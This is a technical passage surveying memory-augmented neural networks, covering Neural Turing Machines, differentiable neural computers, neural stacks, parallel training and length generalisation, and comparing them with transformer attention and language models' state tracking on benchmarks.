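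Prasad and colleagues propose dropping the index and putting simple processors next to the memory cells. These calculate an approximate distance from the query to every stored vector at once, and only the closest candidates leave the chip for an exact comparison. The system has not been built, but in simulations it handled 52.7 times as many queries per second as a compressed index on an Intel processor, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each chip would be 50% larger than a conventional one of the same type.

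Content-addressable memory, which engineers have used for decades to look up addresses in network equipment, compares a query with every stored key at the same time. Each cell holds part of a key and compares it with the corresponding part of the query, and a wire along each row combines the results. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) proposes such a chip as the external memory of a memory-augmented network. *Unveiling Search-Robust One-Shot Learning Operation in FeTFT-Based Ternary Content-Addressable Memory* applies one made of ferroelectric transistors to one-shot learning, and gives the time and energy that search takes in these networks as one reason.

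Content-addressable memory hardware is difficult to write to. According to Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*, cells that can be rewritten quickly are either large or lose their contents without power, while dense cells that keep their contents are slow to write and wear out. Most demonstrations so far involve data that is searched often and changed rarely, and Manea and colleagues call hardware for rapidly changing contents "comparatively under-explored". A read-only memory network would therefore suit existing chips better than a Neural Turing Machine, which also writes to its memory.

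### Why the steps have to run in order

Sparse access and faster memory chips do not change the last column of the earlier table, because each step must wait for the one before it. When the differentiable neural computer followed a route through the Underground, for example, it could not look up the connection north from Green Park until it had read that the previous connection led there. A task of 65,536 steps therefore has to run them one at a time.

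Some recurrent calculations look just as sequential but are not. Take a single number v that starts at 0 and changes as follows:

1. v ← 0.5v + 4
2. v ← 0.5v + 6
3. v ← 0.5v + 2
4. v ← 0.5v + 9

Done in order, the steps give 4, 8, 6 and 12. Steps 1 and 2 combine into v ← 0.25v + 8, and steps 3 and 4 combine into v ← 0.25v + 10. Two processors can compute these combinations at the same time, without knowing v. In the second and final round, one processor applies the combined steps 3 and 4 to the value after step 2, which gives 0.25 × 8 + 10 = 12, while another applies step 3 alone and gets 6. This method is called a parallel scan, and *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) works through the same four-step case with matrices. With enough processors, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, so a sequence of 65,536 steps needs about 16 rounds, or a small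 multiple of that.

The scan works because two steps combine into one step of the same simple form, and because all the multipliers and added numbers are known in advance. If the multiplier in step 3 were instead 0.5 when v is above 5 and 0.9 otherwise, a processor couldn't combine steps 3 and 4 until it knew the result of step 2, unless it worked out both possibilities, and the number of possibilities would multiply with every further step. A controller that chooses its next key from what it has just read has the same problem, with a continuous range of possibilities instead of two.

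Once the weightings, erase vectors and add vectors are fixed, each entry of a Neural Turing Machine's memory changes only by a multiplication and an addition, so a parallel scan can calculate all the steps together. Faria and Candido Junior therefore removed everything that makes the weightings and vectors depend on earlier reads. Their heads have no content lookup, and their instructions depend only on the current input, which made the network up to 18.5 times faster than the original. However, the computer has to hold the memory's state at every step of the scan, so storage grows with the number of steps even when the network is not being trained.

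### Guessing the whole sequence at once

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, cite parallel training as a key reason why transformers displaced recurrent networks. Their method trains a recurrent network in parallel while keeping its nonlinear steps, by applying Newton's method for solving equations to the whole sequence. The computer guesses the network's state at every time step, measures how far each guess is from the state the previous guess would produce, and approximates each step by a linear one. A parallel scan then corrects all the guesses together, and the process repeats until each state matches what the previous one produces.

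In principle the corrections could take as many rounds as there are time steps, but three were enough for the networks that Danieli and colleagues tested. The method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the steps in order. They used it to train modified LSTMs and similar networks with 7 billion parameters, which predicted text about as well as transformers of that size. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) cites such methods as evidence against the view that recurrent networks are "inherently sequential".

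An external memory makes this much harder. The linear approximation requires a table of how each number in the state affects every number in the next state. For a state of d numbers, each step's table has d² entries, and combining two tables takes about d³ multiplications. Because the memory is part of the state, d is at least 2,560 for the small Neural Turing Machine that learned to copy, which had 128 locations of 20 numbers, and each table has over 6.5 million entries. With a million locations of 32 numbers, each table would have about a million billion entries. Danieli and colleagues kept their tables small by restricting which parts of the state could affect one another, but a content lookup is meant to let any location affect what the network does next. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) also identifies large states as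 a bottleneck.

The method could also need too many corrections. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* that it is fast when small disturbances die away, with a running time that grows at worst with the square of log T. When disturbances grow, it converges too slowly to be useful. A memory that keeps its contents exactly also keeps any error in them, which puts it on the border between the two cases. A slightly wrong key can also retrieve the wrong item and misdirect every later lookup.

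## Whether external memory lets a network learn rules that work at any length

Graves and colleagues presented the Neural Turing Machine as a network that could infer simple algorithms from examples. An algorithm is a finite set of rules that gives the right output for every valid input, however long. A network that has learned one should therefore handle inputs longer than any in its training data. To judge whether a network has learned an algorithm, researchers usually test this ability, called length generalisation.

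A network that is accurate at the lengths it was trained on may have learned a general rule or memorised the cases. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained a network with a stack to reverse strings of two symbols. When the training strings had fewer than ten symbols, the network failed on longer ones. Only 1,022 such short strings exist, and the researchers think the network memorised them. Longer training strings are far too numerous to memorise, and a network trained on those learned a method that also worked on strings much longer than those in training. Success on long inputs is strong evidence of a rule but not proof, because any test covers a limited range of lengths.

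The claim that external memory lets a network learn an algorithm can mean that the network could carry out the algorithm with some choice of weights, that training sometimes finds such weights, or that training finds them reliably. A mathematical argument can show that the weights exist, and one successful run shows that training can find them. Showing how reliably training finds them requires measuring the success rate over many runs with different random seeds.

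Training may fail to find weights that make a rule work at any length, even when such weights exist. In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) calculated the weights of a network with external memory by hand, so that it finds the smallest number in an array of any length its memory can hold. Other versions sort an array or search for a route. In Leon's experiments, a trained differentiable neural computer learned to find the minimum of short arrays but did not do so reliably on much longer ones.

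### The Turing-completeness argument

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any procedure that a Turing machine can. At each step, a Turing machine follows fixed rules for what to write, which way to move its head and which state to enter next, based on its current state and the symbol under its head.

One can argue that a Neural Turing Machine can do the same because its parts correspond to those of a Turing machine. The controller's activations represent the current state, and the memory locations serve as the squares of the tape. One possible rule is "in state A, on reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state B". To follow it, a controller in state A receives the vector for 0, erases it, adds the vector for 1, shifts the head forward with a strength of 1 and changes its activations to represent B. A large enough recurrent network can represent any finite set of such rules,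 so for any Turing machine, some choice of weights makes the network imitate it. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) notes that Turing completeness often follows in this way for networks that amount to a control unit with an unbounded memory.

One premise is that the memory never runs out. At 32 bits per number, the memory of the 2014 copying network holds 81,920 bits, so it has a finite number of possible contents. *Neural Computers* (2026) concludes that no particular Neural Turing Machine or differentiable neural computer with finite precision is Turing complete, and *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) describes both as able to model only Turing machines with limited space. A laptop has the same limit and still runs algorithms. The practical question is whether the same weights keep working when an engineer adds memory locations.

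Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons is Turing complete without any external memory. Their proof requires activations of unlimited precision, so that the digits of one number can store a Turing machine's entire tape. A 2019 paper reached a similar result for transformers. Turing completeness therefore can't explain why a memory-augmented network would learn better rules than an LSTM or a transformer, because all three are Turing complete under these assumptions.

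External memory has a theoretical advantage when precision is limited. According to *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, recurrent networks with a stack or a growing memory remain Turing complete even when their neurons have bounded precision. The memory grows by adding rows instead of digits of precision. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (Mali, Kifer and Ororbia, 2023) describes one such design and proves that it can simulate any Turing machine in real time with 13 neurons.

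Turing completeness means only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, Kant (2018) calls the Neural Turing Machine and the differentiable neural computer Turing complete, given enough time and memory, but considers them far from able to learn such complex tasks.

### Stacks that a network can learn to use

If the difficulty lies in training, a less flexible memory might work better, because the network has fewer wrong ways to use it. Two groups tried this in 2015 by reviving the neural stacks of the early 1990s.

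Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, worked at Facebook AI Research. Their controller gives a weight to pushing and a weight to popping, which add up to 1. If s(0) is the number on top of the stack, the update is

s(0) ← push × new + pop × s(1)

s(i) ← push × s(i−1) + pop × s(i+1)

where the second line applies to every deeper position. Suppose the stack holds 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 and the new number is 0.7. With a push weight of 0.9, the top becomes 0.67 and the number below it 0.83, close to the 0.7 and 0.9 that a definite push would give. A third action, which leaves the stack alone, is optional. The controller needs at most four numbers to run each stack, whereas a write head in a Neural Turing Machine with 20 numbers per location needs 66.

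Joulin and Mikolov trained networks to predict sequences such as n copies of a followed by n copies of b. They trained on values of n below 20 and tested on values up to 60. The table gives the percentage of values of n that each network handled correctly. A network that had learned only the training lengths would score about 33%.

| Pattern | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Stack network | Stack network with rounding |
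|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, n b's | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| n each of a, b, c and d | 13% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, 2n b's | 23% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, m b's, n + m c's | 33% | 100% | 43% | 100% |

During testing, rounding made the network carry out only the action it weighted most heavily, instead of a blend of actions. This stopped small errors from building up over long sequences.

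A trained network used two stacks to handle the pattern with twice as many b's. For the first half of the b's, it popped one stack and pushed onto the other. When the first stack was empty, the network popped the second until it reached a marker it had left there at the start of the b's.

These patterns need only counting, which an LSTM can do in its cells, and Joulin and Mikolov expected that a finer search for settings would bring the LSTM to 100%. The stack had a clearer advantage when the network had to store a string and reproduce it in reverse, a task on which the LSTM did not generalise. But the harder tasks required repeated restarts from new random seeds, and on binary addition only some runs generalised to longer numbers. On ordinary English text, the stack network did slightly worse than an LSTM, with a perplexity of 118 against 115.

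A partial push in this design permanently mixes neighbouring entries. *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2015) describes a stack that avoids this by giving each stored vector a strength and never altering the vector itself. A pop reduces strengths from the top down, and a read sums the vectors in the same order, weighted by strength, until the weights total 1. Suppose the stack holds one vector with a strength of 0.8. If the controller pops 0.1 and pushes a second vector with a strength of 0.5, the first keeps a strength of 0.7, and the read adds half of each vector.

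They also built a queue, which returns the oldest item first, and a double-ended queue, which lets the controller add or remove items at either end. They trained on strings of 8 to 64 symbols and tested on strings of 65 to 128. The table gives the percentage of test strings that each network got entirely right.

| Task | Best LSTM | With stack | With queue | With double-ended queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
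| Copying | 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Swapping neighbouring symbols | 2% | 0% | 55% | 53% |
| Moving verbs after their objects | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The LSTM had copied 98% of strings correctly at the training lengths, so its failure showed only on longer ones. A restricted memory doesn't help when it returns items in the wrong order for the task. A stack, for example, returns the last item first, which suits reversing a string but not copying one. The LSTM did well on the verb task, perhaps because most of the dependencies in those sentences are short.

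At first, results with the stack depended heavily on the random seed. If the controller tended to pop at the start of training, each vector was removed one step after it was stored, so the network could not learn that keeping it would have helped. Grefenstette and colleagues gave the pop signal a starting bias of −1, and the network then learned the right procedure for short copying tasks with every seed they tried.

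A Neural Turing Machine can also learn to act like a stack without having one built in. *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* describes one that learned to recognise balanced brackets after being trained on strings of fewer than 12 characters. It wrote almost nothing to memory. Instead, it moved its read head one place for each opening bracket and back one place for each closing bracket, so the head's position gave the depth of nesting. The network separated balanced from unbalanced strings perfectly up to about 20 times the training length, where the 128 memory locations probably began to run out. The best LSTM did so up to about twice the training length.

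### Tasks ranked by the memory they need

Delétang and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of memory on the same 15 tasks. In 20,910 training runs, they trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They ranked the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the simplest kind of machine that can solve them. Some tasks need only a machine with a fixed number of states. For example, checking whether a string has an even number of b's takes two states. Other tasks need a stack, and the hardest in the study need a tape on which the machine can reach any square.

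Their stack network used Joulin and Mikolov's design. Their tape network resembled a simplified Neural Turing Machine without content lookup. At each step it could write and then stay or move one place, or it could jump in either direction by the length of the input. The table gives the percentage of output symbols the best run got right. Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks.

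| Task | Memory needed | LSTM | Transformer | Stack network | Tape network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | Fixed states | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 61% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a string twice | Tape | 58% | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| Binary addition | Tape | 56% | 54% | 53% | 100% |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 53% | 52% | 53% | 59% |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol | Tape or counters | 99% | 92% | 78% | 71% |

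The pattern mostly follows the theory, and inspection of the trained networks also supports it. On reversal, the stack network pushed until the input ended and then popped, and on the even-or-odd task it did not use its stack at all.

Delétang and colleagues reported the best of at least ten runs because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the rule at all. They published the averages in an appendix. Counting a task as solved at 90% or more gives:

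| Network | Tasks solved by the best run | Tasks solved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 4 |
| LSTM | 5 | 4 |
| Stack network | 7 | 6 |
| Tape network | 11 | 6 |
| Transformer | 2 | 0 |

So the tape network could learn far more than the stack network, but not reliably. It averaged 74% on binary addition, compared with the stack network's 51%. The stack network had the higher average on all four tasks for which a stack is enough. For instance, it averaged 94% at carrying out a list of pushes and pops, while the tape network averaged 67%. This is good evidence that a more restricted memory is easier to learn to use, provided it can still do what the task requires.

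The tape network also had the advantage that its head could jump by exactly the length of the input, from the end of a string back to its start. The 2014 network had to learn to make this move by content lookup. The results therefore show that a well-chosen memory structure helps a network to generalise, but they are weaker evidence about a general-purpose memory such as the differentiable neural computer's, which the study did not include.

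Transformers did badly partly because they label each symbol with its position, and longer inputs have positions that never occurred in training. Another weakness, in a task about counting moves around a circle, was that the transformer's attention averaged over the input, so it measured the proportion of each kind of move instead of the number. One extra move changes that proportion by 5 percentage points in a sequence of 20 but by only 0.2 in a sequence of 500.

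### More steps before answering

No network learned binary multiplication. The usual method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length, but these networks took only a fixed number of steps per symbol.

The differentiable neural computer faced a tighter limit in the shortest-path task, where it had ten steps to plan a route through a graph of any size. Shamshoum and colleagues argue that no constant number of steps can be enough for every graph. A network might pack several connections into one memory location and read them together, but this reduces the steps needed by only a limited factor, and that number still grows with the graph.

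Researchers trained several networks with a fixed number of planning steps and one that took as many steps as the graph had connections. The training graphs had at most 75 connections. On larger graphs, the network with ten steps did poorly, while the one that adjusted its steps to the graph did much better. Only the network with the largest fixed number of steps came close, and it took four times as much computation to train.

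The two networks had learned different procedures. When Shamshoum and colleagues varied the number of steps after training, the ten-step network worked only with about 5 to 15 steps. The other network needed roughly one step per connection to find the answer, then kept it in memory through any remaining steps.

Some training runs failed even with the growing number of steps, and the networks from those runs could not hold an answer in this way. Shamshoum and colleagues trained these networks further with a random number of extra steps, so that the timing of the response was unpredictable. The networks then learned to hold their answers and generalised better. Adding the same average number of steps without randomness made little difference.

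Extra steps did not help with associative recall, which needs little computation once the items are in memory. They also did not solve the problem of finding the fewest connections whose removal splits a graph in two. Solving it takes so many steps that training became long and unstable, so vanishing gradients limit how much extra steps can help.

### The parallelizable Neural Turing Machine

Faria and Candido Junior measured how well a Neural Turing Machine can generalise and how often it does. They compared the original design with a simplified version that they could train using a parallel scan.

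Besides content lookup, the simplified design drops the interpolation gate, sharpening and, in its memory layer, the controller's state. A write replaces old content with new in one operation:

M(i) ← (1 − w(i)) M(i) + w(i) u

Here u is the new content and w(i) is the head's weight at location i. As in a Turing machine, a head reads or writes where it is and then moves. Each write head writes to its own part of each location, so the heads do not overwrite one another.

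To limit blur without sharpening, Faria and Candido Junior set any shift strength below 0.01 to zero during testing and rescaled the rest, which made any shift with a strength above 0.99 exact.

This network has no controller state, so it uses its own output to keep track of a calculation. To find whether a string has an odd or even number of a's, it outputs a digit after each letter, 0 if the count so far is odd and 1 if it is even. For aaabba, the output is 010001. Each digit depends only on the previous digit, which the network receives back as input, and the next letter, which it reads from memory. In one trained network, a write head stored the letters in consecutive locations, and a read head then read them in the same order to produce the output. The complete network also had a simple recurrent layer before the memory that summarised earlier symbols, so it did not rely entirely on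 its output.

They trained ten networks of each kind on each of six tasks, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 120. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right, including the intermediate steps. The table gives the share of correct answers for the best run. The transformer's figure is for the best of four ways of encoding position.

| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Original Neural Turing Machine | Parallelizable version |
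|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 0.09 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position on a circle | 0.04 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a string | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing a string twice | 0.09 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Binary addition | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training can therefore find weights that handle inputs three times as long as any in training, at least on these tasks, but it does not do so reliably. Only 35% of runs with the original design and 55% with the simplified design were perfect.

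Most of the other runs came close to perfect accuracy. The original design averaged 0.97 over all runs and about 0.95 over its imperfect ones. The simplified design averaged 0.93 over all runs and about 0.84 over its imperfect ones. When the simplified design failed, it tended to fail completely, with accuracy in many runs falling to zero at some length between 70 and 120. The original's accuracy declined more gradually. Faria and Candido Junior suggest that cutting off small shift strengths may not fully prevent errors from accumulating.

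The simplified design's speed advantage grew from 3.6 times on sequences of 8 symbols to 18.5 times on sequences of 65,536. Nearly all of the advantage came from the parallel scan, since the two designs ran at similar speeds without it. The scan helps when the whole sequence is available in advance, as in training. It can't speed up generating an answer, because the network has to produce each symbol before using it as input.

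Several features of the experiment made generalisation easier. The training data included every intermediate step of the calculations, and Faria and Candido Junior expect the simplified design to struggle where such steps are missing or unreliable. They also enlarged the memory from 96 locations to 256 for the tests, so the networks never ran short of space. The tasks were simple, and no network had more than about 300,000 parameters.

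### Transformers and longer inputs

The transformers in this comparison had about 250,000 parameters and five layers, so the architecture may be capable of more than their best score of 0.65. The way a transformer produces its output can also affect its score. Delétang and colleagues' main transformer had to produce its whole answer at once and scored 53% at writing a string twice. A version that generated one symbol at a time, feeding each back as input, solved that task perfectly but did no better on most of the others.

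Faria and Candido Junior cite work from 2025 in which transformers learned to track a changing state by writing out their reasoning. This work includes a proof that transformers can learn such reasoning in a form that extends to longer inputs. Faria and Candido Junior object that results of this kind do not always carry over to new lengths, and may depend on special training objectives or on carefully structured steps that ordinary training data lacks. Their own networks also depended on structured steps, which they gave to the transformers in their experiment too.

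The theoretical limits are also similar. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do some simple arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. Earlier work had shown that transformers can imitate a Turing machine on inputs up to a set length by writing out intermediate steps. A Neural Turing Machine with a fixed number of memory locations has a similar limit, but an engineer can raise it by adding locations.

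## Whether transformer attention is the same kind of memory

Most large language models are transformers, and a transformer also reads by content from a store of vectors. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, three matrices of trained weights turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of their values, and adds the result to the token's vector. A small feedforward network then processes each vector separately. Researchers call such a layer causal because it doesn't use later tokens.

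While generating text, a transformer keeps the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed to avoid recalculating them. This key-value cache meets most of the tests for an external memory. It grows without adding weights, a lookup can pick out one entry, and the entries last until the end of the text. But the model can't change an entry after storing it.

### The two read formulas

The end-to-end memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues reads by

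p(i) = softmax(u · m(i)), o = Σ p(i) c(i)

and a transformer layer reads by

p(j) = softmax(q · k(j) / √d), o = Σ p(j) v(j)

where d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores of long vectors from growing so large that one entry takes all the weight. Otherwise the formulas match term by term.

| End-to-end memory network | Transformer layer |
|---|---|
| Query u, made from the question | Query q, made from the current token's vector |
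| Matching vector m(i) of a sentence | Key k(j) of a token |
| Output vector c(i) of a sentence | Value v(j) of a token |
| After a hop, u + o is the next query | After attention, the token's vector plus o continues upwards |

The designs differ more in how they use the formula than in the formula itself. A memory network takes one question about a finished story, whereas a transformer makes a new query at every token, and usually several in parallel "heads". Each hop of a memory network searches vectors made directly from the original sentences. A transformer layer searches keys and values made from the output of the layer below, so the entry stored for a token can already include information retrieved for that token in earlier layers.

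### The Tang and Xie equivalence

Tang and Xie argue that a causal attention layer is exactly a differentiable neural computer with most of its parts removed. They define a "stateless" version whose feedforward controller keeps nothing from one step to the next. At each step, the controller turns the input into a key and a value, and the system adds the value to the memory as a new row. Nothing erases or changes a row after that. The read heads find rows by content only.

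Tang and Xie prove that for any causal attention layer, some stateless differentiable neural computer returns the same vector at every position. The memory matrix corresponds to the list of values, each read head corresponds to an attention head, and the mixing of the read vectors corresponds to the matrix that combines the heads' results. The free gates, the allocation formula, the temporal links and the controller's own state have no counterpart in the transformer. Tang and Xie extend the result to translation-style transformers, in which one network reads the source text and another writes the output. These have two memories, a fixed one for the source and a growing one for the output.

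The proof has a gap. A transformer scores the current token's query against the stored keys, but the proof scores the current token's key against the stored values and never uses the query matrix. If two earlier tokens have the same value but different keys, a transformer can give them different weights, while the memory in the proof must give them equal weights because it holds only values.

This is easy to repair by letting each location hold a key and a value and comparing the query with the key alone, but the result is closer to a key-value memory network than to the differentiable neural computer, which compares its key with everything in a location. Csordás and Schmidhuber had to add masks to get around that full comparison. The proof also assumes an inner product instead of cosine similarity, and a memory that gains a row at every step instead of one with a fixed number of locations.

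With those changes the equivalence holds, but mostly because the definition has already removed everything to do with writing to memory. The equivalence puts attention firmly in the same family as the earlier read heads, but it doesn't show whether the removed parts were useful.

### The argument that transformers replaced read-write memory

The argument against the older designs is that most of their benefit came from content lookup. Transformers also have content lookup, and they train in parallel, so engineers can make them far larger. On this view, a memory that the network must learn to write to adds overhead but little benefit.

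The premise about content lookup holds for question answering but not for copying. Franke and colleagues removed the differentiable neural computer's temporal links with little loss on the bAbI question-answering tasks. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) describes a network that handles most of the differentiable neural computer's usual benchmark tasks without any content lookup. A trained classifier picks the memory location directly, although it needs training data that shows the correct memory accesses. The network also never erases anything, so the benchmarks may be a weak test of writable memory.

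Transformers have content lookup, but that was not enough to solve the bAbI tasks. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) trained a standard transformer jointly on all 20 tasks, with 10,000 examples per task. The best of ten runs had an error of 22.1% and failed 12 tasks, whereas the differentiable neural computer's average error was 16.7%. The transformer overfitted at every size they tried.

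The Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly instead of a stack of different layers, much like a memory network whose hops share their matrices. It had an error of 0.47% on bAbI and failed no task. A version that chose its own number of steps reached 0.29%, and it averaged 2.3 steps for questions that needed one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. *PonderNet* (2021) later reported 0.15% with about a sixth as many steps. Repeated lookup was therefore enough for bAbI, without erasing or allocating memory, though these networks do recalculate the vector at every position on each step.

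The premise about parallel training has the strongest support. A differentiable neural computer has to finish one read before it can compute its next step. In a transformer layer, a token's key and value depend only on the layer below, and the whole text is available in advance during training, so the layer can process every position at once. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the number of sequential steps therefore depends only on the number of layers. A text of 65,536 tokens might need 100 steps instead of 65,536. The transformer also does not have to learn a policy for writing to memory, which removes one source of unreliable training. Flan-U-PaLM, a transformer from 2022, has 540 billion parameters, while the Neural Turing Machine that learned to sort in 2014 had about half a million.

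This explains very well why engineers chose transformers, but it is weaker evidence that writable memory is useless, because none of these studies compares a transformer with a differentiable neural computer of similar size trained on the same text.

### A cache that only grows

A transformer can't free an entry it no longer needs, so its cache grows with every token. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, where keys and values have 4,096 numbers each per layer at two bytes per number, every token adds about half a megabyte, and 100,000 tokens take up 52 GB. The model also compares each new token's query with every stored key, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total. A differentiable neural computer's memory stays the same size however long the input is, but the network has to learn to free what it has finished with so that it can reuse the space.

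A transformer also cannot replace an old value with a new one. The usual reply is that it can add a newer entry instead and look up the latest. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, both entries match a query about x, and their positions show which came last. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a single layer can imitate overwriting in this way for a text of any length. The proof assumes idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best match, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text.

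Attention in real transformers is soft, so old entries still receive some of the weight. Suppose the current entry scores 3 points higher than each old one. It gets 95% of the weight against one old entry, but only 24% against 64. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer and likewise shows that several old values can together outweigh the current one. A transformer has no equivalent of the memory wiping that Csordás and Schmidhuber added to the differentiable neural computer.

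### A fixed number of layers per token

A more basic objection concerns depth. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, consider any task in which a state has to change with each new input:

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

Information in a transformer flows only upwards through the layers and forwards through the sequence. If the model calculates the state s(t−1) in layer 5, it can calculate s(t) from it in layer 6 at the earliest, so the number of layers limits how many times the model can update the state. A recurrent controller doesn't have this limit because it feeds its state back into the network at each step, but this feedback also prevents it from being trained on all the steps in parallel.

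Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Fred, who takes the day off, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then wrote that Fred was highly likely to find an ATM there. Their explanation draws on a study of another model, which resolved "bank" to its river meaning only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers that processed later words had no access to that result. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

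Some tasks need fewer than one layer per update because their updates can be combined in pairs, layer by layer, as in a parallel scan. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that one kind of entity tracking with n changes needs about log n + 1 layers, or 11 layers for 1,000 changes if the logarithm is to base 2. But the number of layers still has to grow with the text. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), no transformer of fixed depth can express the hardest kinds of state tracking at every length. One example is the shell game, in which a ball is hidden under one of several cups and someone keeps swapping them. This result depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, an unproved conjecture about what shallow circuits can compute.

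The standard reply is that a model can write its state down. When it generates "the ball is now under cup 2", those tokens enter the bottom layer as new input, and the state passes through every layer again. Models that reason in text before answering do this routinely.

Mozer and colleagues accept that writing out intermediate states gets round the depth limit, but call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as which kind of bank Fred went to. It also takes a lot of computation, because every intermediate state needs at least one token. And a model may fail to use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. It chose 42 in its reasoning, but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

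### A language model as a universal computer

In principle, a language model with external memory it can write to can carry out any computation. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, first describes the limits of a model without such memory. A model that reads at most, say, 4,096 tokens and always gives the same output for the same input has only finitely many possible inputs, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

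Schuurmans then connected Flan-U-PaLM to a dictionary, an external memory that stores values under names. The system repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches the next prompt from a memory entry called "op" and inserts any stored values that the prompt refers to.
2. The language model responds to the prompt.
3. A simple pattern-matching program finds assignments in the response, such as a new value for "op", and stores them in the dictionary.

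The prompts encode a universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine. This one has 15 states and two symbols, which makes 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol it reads, so there are only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and every response was correct. Because the model never receives any other prompt, the check proves that the system, given unlimited memory, imitates the machine for as long as it runs.

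The result is not evidence about learning, because the model's weights stayed frozen and Schuurmans wrote the program by hand. At each step the model only had to evaluate a simple instruction, usually with one if-then condition, while ordinary code handled the memory and its exact addresses. Even so, some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to if-then-else conditions. Graves and colleagues had wanted their network to learn from examples both the procedure and how to use the memory, which is a much harder problem.

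Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, acknowledge that the pattern-matching code weakened the earlier result and do without it. Their system reads a few symbols at the front of a long string, adds the model's output to the end, and moves forward one symbol, so the string works as a queue. With one fixed prompt, gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine that works this way.

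This result is the strongest theoretical support for the view that generated text can serve as working memory. However, ordinary generation puts each new token directly after the text the model has just read, rather than at the far end of a queue. The string can also grow far beyond what the model reads at once, so it closely resembles an external memory.

### Tracking a value that keeps changing

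*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested how well newer entries substitute for overwriting by giving models long series of updates to the same keys and asking for the latest values. Wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the right key. They tended to come from just before the final update when there were few updates, and from much further back when there were more.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a similar test of 39 models with 1 billion to 2.5 trillion parameters. Each prompt assigned values to 46 categories, such as "visual art: baroque", and reassigned them in mixed order. With three assignments per category, the models recalled the latest value 94% of the time. With 300 per category, or 13,800 in all, they recalled the latest value 3% of the time and the first value 25% of the time. Larger models were better at recalling the first value but not significantly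 better at recalling the latest. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 ranked first of the 39 on first values but 35th on latest values. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception and did almost equally well on both.

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause inside smaller models. Their prompts repeatedly reassigned one variable, with unrelated lines to control the length. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of that variable. A related test used dialogues about changing preferences. When the model answered with an old value, a simple classifier could still recover the current one from the model's final layer, giving it an average probability of 85%. Attention to old values was also higher in the failures. Most of these errors disappeared when the researchers redirected attention towards the current value without changing any weights, so the model had kept the right information but failed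 to select it.

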